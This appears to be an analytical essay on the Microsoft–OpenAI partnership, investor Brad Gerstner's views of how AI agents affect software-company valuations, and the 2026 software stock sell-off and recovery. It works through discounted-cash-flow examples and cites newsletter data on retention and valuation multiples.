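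Gerstner pressed Nadella on circular deals, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. The Decoder had described Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as money that flowed back into Microsoft's cloud business. Nadella answered that Microsoft's $13.5 billion had paid for training and that Microsoft had never counted it as revenue. He had given much the same explanation in 2024. He said other companies' deals deserved scrutiny, but that "circularity ultimately will be tested by demand".

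### The partnership in late 2026

The two companies have since loosened the agreement further. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in June that the new terms let Microsoft compete with OpenAI directly. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reported that Microsoft released more of its own models in November. Microsoft no longer follows Nadella's 2024 argument against training the same kind of model twice. If he still believes that models are easy to copy, he may see building one as a fairly inexpensive way to avoid depending on a supplier.

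He has good reason to want insurance. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). In 2024 Gerstner had put the revenue of Microsoft's whole AI business at about $10 billion a year. Microsoft's filings suggested that around 70% of its AI revenue came from OpenAI, Corden reported in August in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026). Nadella had assured Gerstner in October 2025 that the $400 billion of signed contracts was "pretty diversified". That total didn't include OpenAI's new $250 billion commitment to Azure, which was still to come a year later, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

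Microsoft now earns money from OpenAI at a rate of $40 billion a year, about three times the revenue that Gerstner quoted for OpenAI in 2025. Either OpenAI's sales have grown enormously or its investors are paying part of the bill. Both may well be true, and Microsoft's figure doesn't show how much each contributes. Gerstner's question to Altman now also applies to Microsoft, because if OpenAI couldn't keep up its payments, Microsoft would lose revenue and be left with data centers it built partly for OpenAI.

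### Safety

At the end of the 2024 interview, Gerstner asked Nadella to compare open models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. He combined this with a question about how countries and companies could work together on safe AI, and pointed out that people could distill models and put them to unwanted uses.

Nadella's reply was mostly about business. He said that open and closed models were two strategies for gaining network effects, and that he had never seen the choice as a religious war. Meta was giving away its Llama models in the hope that they would become the AI equivalent of Linux, the free operating system, and Nadella said he would have done the same. He thought a consortium might do this better than any single company, since Linux had succeeded with support from companies including Microsoft, IBM and Oracle.

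Nadella regarded safety as a separate issue. He thought open and closed models should meet the same standards, and he expected AI safety bodies to set them. He said no government or society would accept a "wait and see" approach to AI, especially where national security was at stake. Gerstner then thanked him and praised the "American team" of technology leaders.

With so little time, neither host asked what the standards should be or who would enforce them. The same standard would also work differently for open and closed models. A developer can fix or switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall an open model from the people who have downloaded it. A regulator would have to test open models more strictly before release or accept more risk from them. Nadella had said earlier that developers can't easily stop rivals from distilling their models. A distilled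 copy may lack the original's safeguards. That concern was close to Gerstner's point, which Nadella didn't respond to.

Gerstner returned to regulation in October 2025, this time because he thought there was too much of it. American states were passing their own AI laws, and he regretted that Congress had dropped a plan to override them. He said he still wanted regulation, but as one set of federal rules. Altman said he didn't know how OpenAI was supposed to comply with Colorado's law. Nadella thought Microsoft and OpenAI would manage, but that startups would struggle with so many different rules. He called safety "very important" and wanted to deal with it at the federal level. Ideally, he wanted a single framework for the United States and the European Union, though he agreed this was unlikely.

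## Gerstner's own view of what agents do to software companies

Nadella forecast how business software will work, whereas Gerstner, who invests in software companies, focuses on what those companies are worth. He argued, mostly in early 2026, that AI has made their profits 10 to 30 years from now so hard to predict that investors will no longer pay much for those distant profits. He could be right even if Nadella's four premises are wrong, because investors only have to believe that agents might replace business applications.

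The fullest account is in TBPN Digest's *SaaS pocalypse* (2026), a summary from 10 February that mixes Gerstner's views with other people's commentary. It credits him with arguing that the fall in software shares was rational. Three years earlier, Salesforce had traded at 35 times its free cash flow because investors could predict that cash flow. Since then, software shares had halved, although the companies weren't missing their targets. Investors had put the future cash flows into "the too hard bucket", meaning they had given up trying to value them. Gerstner thought this would change only if software companies could show that AI was making them grow faster.

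Two other reports of his views are less reliable. gentic.news' *AI Uncertainty Drives Software Stock Sell-Off, Says Altimeter's Gerstner* (2026) is the source for the figure of 10 to 30 years, and describes these cash flows as "suddenly not that clearly visible". An AI system wrote the article from a clip shared by a commentator, so the wording may not be Gerstner's. The harshest version comes from a reader's question to the investment research firm 5i Research (2026). The reader had watched Gerstner on CNBC on 9 February and understood him to say that software companies that didn't adapt to AI were "just about done".

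His own words at a UBS summit for venture capital investors were milder. "It's the Innovator's Dilemma in real time," he said, according to UBS's *The Great Displacement*. The phrase describes established companies that are slow to adopt a new technology because it threatens the products they already profit from. Suppose a vendor charges $100 a month per user, and a customer has 200 support staff. If the vendor sells an agent that does half of the staff's work, the customer may cut 100 users. The vendor would then lose $10,000 a month unless it could charge at least that much for the agent. A startup could sell the same agent without losing any existing revenue.

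### Why distant profits matter

Investors value a company by adding up its future profits, after reducing each one to allow for the wait and the risk. If they use a discount rate r, they treat $1 of profit a year from now as worth 1/(1+r) dollars today. Suppose profits grow at a rate g, which must be lower than r. Then the share of the company's value that comes from profits after year N is:

((1+g)/(1+r))^N

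Someone who gave up the first N years of profit would own the same growing stream, starting N years later. Each year of delay multiplies the profits by 1+g and divides their present value by 1+r, which gives the formula. With growth of 5% and a discount rate of 10%, about 63% of the value comes from profits after year 10. Years 11 to 30, the period Gerstner was talking about, account for 38% of the value, and later years for 25%.

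Doubts about those years can therefore lower a share price even while current profits hold up. For example, a company that will earn $100 million next year is worth $2 billion at these rates, or 20 times that profit. If investors decide there is a 40% chance that agents will wipe out all its profits after year 10, its value falls by a quarter, to about $1.5 billion, even though next year's profit is unchanged.

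For the price to halve in this way, investors would have to put the chance at about 80%, which seems very high. They may also have raised the discount rate. At 12% instead of 10%, the company is worth $1.43 billion before allowing for agents, and about $1.13 billion after including the 40% chance.

Uncertainty alone doesn't have to lower a price. If agents were as likely to double a company's later profits as to wipe them out, the average forecast would stay the same. Gerstner's argument works only if investors expect agents to do more harm than good, or demand a higher return for the risk. Both seem plausible for software. Agents threaten many vendors at once, so a fund can't avoid the risk by buying shares in more of them. It can partly protect itself by also owning AI companies, as Altimeter does.

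Salesforce fits Gerstner's description well. At 35 times free cash flow and a 10% discount rate, investors were counting on growth of about 7% a year forever, with roughly 77% of the value coming from cash flows more than ten years away. In February 2026 Salesforce reported annual revenue of $41.5 billion, up 10%, and free cash flow of $14.4 billion, up 16%. Its shares had already fallen more than 28% since the start of the year, according to Reuters' *Salesforce forecasts annual revenue below estimates, shares fall* (2026). Salesforce's annual revenue forecast was only about 0.1% below analysts' expectations, and the shares fell nearly 4% more after it came out.

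### Which companies Gerstner expects to gain

Gerstner doesn't expect all software companies to suffer. In a CNBC interview on 28 May, which Podcast Digest's *The ROI reckoning arrives* (2026) summarizes, he said that Snowflake, Databricks and ClickHouse, which sell databases and data analysis tools, were "in the token flow". Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and these databases do more work when customers use more tokens. By contrast, he thought applications like Salesforce competed more directly with AI companies. Snowflake had just reported growth of 33%, against a forecast of 27%.

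This is almost the reverse of Nadella's original order of events, in which customers start replacing the back ends once agents have taken over the logic. Gerstner expects some of the companies that store data to be among the winners. But the two men were mostly thinking of different databases. Nadella meant those inside business applications, while Snowflake usually holds copies of data from many applications so that a company can analyze them together.

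Gerstner also thinks AI companies can earn money that software vendors never could. "They're competing with labor budgets," he said on the All-In podcast in 2026. A company spends far more on its sales staff than on CRM subscriptions, so an agent that does some of the staff's work can cost much more than the software. On the same show, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that, outside small tests, he couldn't find a single good example of AI producing a lasting increase in a large company's profit margins.

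Gerstner in effect replied at the podcast's annual summit in September. According to 许's *“AI交易”还能继续吗？*, he said that rising margins had added about 0.38 percentage points a year to Nasdaq companies' earnings-per-share growth between 2015 and 2025, and he thought AI was pushing this above one point. His examples were Uber, which planned to grow by about 20% without adding employees, and Snowflake, which had frozen hiring while expecting growth of about 30%. These were plans, so they don't meet Palihapitiya's request for lasting results. But they suggest a problem for vendors that charge per user, because a customer that stops hiring has little reason to buy more subscriptions.

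In the same talk he said technology shares had risen 15% in 2026, but chip companies accounted for about 70% of the Nasdaq's gains. General software had hardly moved. He attributed the market's rise to profits, which had grown about 26% while valuations relative to profits had fallen a little. Most of the benefit was going to companies that supplied chips and other equipment for data centers.

### The $180 billion test

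Whether this can last depends on somebody paying to use the data centers. Gerstner asked Altman about this in 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 he was calling it "the number one question in the market", according to the CEOInterviews.AI profile *Brad Gerstner*. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, were together bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year. At the summit, Gerstner said that rate would have to reach at least $180 billion by the end of December to justify what investors were paying for AI shares.

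Gerstner thought revenue would have to grow past $200 billion to $450 billion, then $800 billion, and eventually close to $1 trillion to keep up with the cloud companies' building plans. He didn't expect a lack of demand to prevent this. He estimated that a 4% share of the potential market would bring in $1.2 trillion, which implies a total market of about $30 trillion, including advertising, software and the work of office employees.

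The three companies' revenues may overlap. On 12 June, the day SpaceX went public, Gerstner said on *CNBC Halftime Report with Brad Gerstner* (2026) that SpaceX had won $27 billion of AI computing business from Anthropic and Google within six weeks. If a customer pays Anthropic $10 and Anthropic pays SpaceX $3 of it for computing power, the combined revenue is $13, although the customer paid only $10. The total could therefore rise quickly without an equal rise in customer spending.

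The test also provides little evidence about business applications. Revenue could pass $180 billion because people buy more ChatGPT subscriptions, or because companies use agents for work they used to pay employees to do. In both cases Salesforce might keep all its customers. If revenue falls short, that could hurt chip companies badly without helping software vendors.

### What Altimeter owns

By November, Gerstner was more confident about who would win. Lange (2026), in *Brad Gerstner Says AI Is at Its 'Google 2005' Moment*, reports that he told CNBC on 16 November that Anthropic and OpenAI would "capture the lion's share of the economic value". He compared them to Google after it had beaten the other search engines. An obvious difficulty, which Lange's article points to, is that Google's own Gemini had reached a billion users and Google's cloud revenue had risen 103%. Gerstner also named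 two winners, although the search comparison implies only one.

Gerstner disclosed his interest in Anthropic and OpenAI, saying, "We're major shareholders in both." Altimeter was also ordering $5 billion of shares in Anthropic's planned stock market listing, more than five times its largest previous order of this kind. It had owned SpaceX shares before the company listed and bought more that day, so it had a stake in all three companies in his revenue test.

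*Billionaire Brad Gerstner's Altimeter Opened a $680 Million Tesla Stake* (Beren, 2026) reports that Altimeter's filing for the end of September showed $9.8 billion in just 16 stocks. Nvidia was the largest holding, but Gerstner had cut it to a small one by mid-November. Altimeter had sold all its shares in Qualcomm and Applied Materials and had bought an option that gains value if a fund of chip stocks falls. The Anthropic order equaled about half of this portfolio. Such filings don't cover private companies, so they leave out some of Altimeter's most important AI investments.

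Gerstner's trades don't always follow from his opinion of a business. In May he still praised Snowflake and personally owned a lot of its stock, but he had sold it from Altimeter's funds. Snowflake's shares had risen 10% that year, while shares of the memory-chip maker Micron had risen about 200%. He probably still owned Snowflake shares when he used the company as an example in September.

### Jamin Ball's defense of systems of record

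Jamin Ball, who works with Gerstner at Altimeter, publishes Clouded Judgement, a newsletter on cloud software, with a notice that its views are his own. In *Long Live Systems of Record* (2025), he argued that agents make it more important for a company to have one authoritative version of its data, which is held in a database called a system of record.

Ball's best example is an agent that has to report annual recurring revenue to the board. The sales and finance departments have different figures because they exclude different things. People can discuss which figure to use, but an agent needs a rule. If it starts with the wrong number, every later step it automates will build on that mistake. Ball concluded that somebody must decide which number is official, record what it means and control who may change it.

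Gerstner agreed with Nadella that the screens of business applications would matter less, and he expected agents to become the main users of the databases underneath. He also thought some of the authoritative data would move to products like Snowflake and Databricks. This is a convincing case against throwing out systems of record, but it doesn't show that today's vendors will keep growing.

Ball worried about that in Clouded Judgement's *Software Is Dead...Again...For Real this Time...Maybe?* (2026), published on 6 February, during the sell-off. He saw no short-term danger from "vibe coding", in which people have AI write software without looking closely at the code. He thought companies would still prefer to pay a vendor for security, support and maintenance. He mentioned a chief executive whose very large business had just started moving to SAP because there was no AI-native equivalent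 and he didn't want his engineers to build one.

But he expected agents to capture most of the new revenue, and guessed that perhaps 10% of the older software companies would get a good share of it. He thought the market was wrong in the short term and probably right in the long term. This is compatible with Gerstner's view. If the imaginary company's profits grow at 2% a year instead of 5%, its value falls from $2 billion to $1.25 billion even if it never loses a customer.

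Later in 2026, in Clouded Judgement's *Systems of Record Won the SaaS Era*, Ball argued that the company controlling agents' permissions would have the strongest position. He called this company a clearinghouse, after the institutions that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. It would decide which agents could act on which data and keep a record of what they did. He thought customers would find it even harder to leave than a system of record. Microsoft, Salesforce, Snowflake and Databricks were competing for the position, so an older vendor could still win it. By November, in Ball (2026), *The Agent Cloud*, he was writing about the computing infrastructure that millions of agents would need. He thought it could become much bigger than the traditional cloud.

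### The sell-off and the recovery

Software shares fell sharply in early February 2026, after Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Ball reported that IGV, a software stock fund, had lost about 20% in a week. *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped*, by the consulting firm Bain, reported that broad software indexes were down about 15% in a few weeks and 25% from their highs of the past year. Some investors were more pessimistic than Gerstner. Nick Evans, who runs a technology fund at Polar Capital, thought few kinds of software would survive apart from infrastructure and cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *AI poses existential threat to software, fund manager warns* (2026).

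What customers did is more useful evidence than share prices, which show what investors feared. Bain put average gross retention at about 90% or better. This is the share of last year's subscription revenue that a vendor keeps from the same customers, before counting anything extra they buy. Customers were not abandoning their software in large numbers, but many had contracts lasting a year or more, so the figure would be slow to reflect any decision to leave.

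It also can't show why revenue was lost. In Bain's example, a customer that used to buy 500 subscriptions buys 450 and lets an agent do the rest. If every customer did this, agents would be replacing users while the application stayed, and retention would be 90%. Retention would also be 90% if one customer in ten left, which could happen for many reasons.

Ball's newsletters show how far prices moved away from business results. The table gives his medians for listed cloud software companies. Net retention is gross retention plus extra purchases by existing customers, so it can exceed 100%.

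| Median | 12 December 2025 | 6 February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company value as a multiple of next year's expected revenue | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Expected revenue growth | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Free cash flow as a share of revenue | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Net retention | 108% | 108% | 110% |

Between December and February, valuations fell by 27% while the business figures barely changed. This comparison is limited evidence because only a few companies had reported new results by 6 February. The last column is better evidence. By then, valuations had fallen further, but growth, cash flow and retention had all improved slightly. This is what Gerstner's explanation predicts, though it doesn't show that investors were right about the distant future.

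In May, Activant Capital found that its index of 77 software companies had fallen more than 20% since November 2025. It also noted that Salesforce said its number of users was still growing, and that ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT requests, reported 25% more users. Customers of GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, were releasing 35% to 45% more software per user with the help of AI. But GitLab charges per user, and its revenue was growing more slowly than at any time since it went public. These figures suggest that agents had so far done more damage to per-user pricing than to the applications themselves.

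Activant also looked at small early investments in American and European startups in 2025. Only 27% competed directly with an established software company, but Activant thought 93% posed some threat to one. That supports Ball's worry about who will get the growth. AI companies were still buying ordinary business software, however. Gurley had asked Nadella in 2024 whether companies starting from scratch with AI would need CRM. In 2026 he told CNBC that Anthropic used Salesforce and Workday, according to The Daily Upside.

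Then software shares recovered. *Defying Gravity* (Neil and Brown, 2026), by two investors at Battery Ventures, reported on 2 September that major software stocks had rallied the week before, "more than erasing their losses" from the sell-off. It gave no index or list of companies. Two weeks later, Gerstner said general software was almost flat for the year, which suggests that the recovery was real, but it probably didn't reach every company. On 26 August, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, a commentary by Henriques and two colleagues (2026), still had Salesforce down about 20% for the year, so the stock would have needed to rise about 25% to make up the loss.

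Henriques argued in a commentary that investors had misjudged Salesforce, since agents would need its customer data. Revenue from its agent product, Agentforce, had reached $1.5 billion a year, up from $100 million 18 months earlier. Gerstner had asked for this kind of evidence in February, but Agentforce still made up only about 3% of Salesforce's revenue. The company was growing at about 10% overall, so Agentforce had not yet made it grow much faster.

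The recovery doesn't prove that agents are harmless to business applications. If investors in the imaginary company stop believing in the 40% chance of disaster, its price returns to $2 billion with no change in its profits. Neil and Brown thought the market had stopped worrying about the wrong danger. They expected AI startups to sell customers new systems of record, but didn't expect many customers to build their own software.

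They pointed out that at 90% retention only about a tenth of a market is open to new vendors each year. In a $5 billion market, a startup that competes for 60% of the open business and wins a third of the contests adds about $100 million a year. If retention fell to 60%, the startup would add nearly $400 million. Battery invests in such startups and says some of them are already displacing old systems, but the 60% retention rate is hypothetical. If retention did fall that far, it would support Nadella's forecast about back ends much better than the fall in share prices did.
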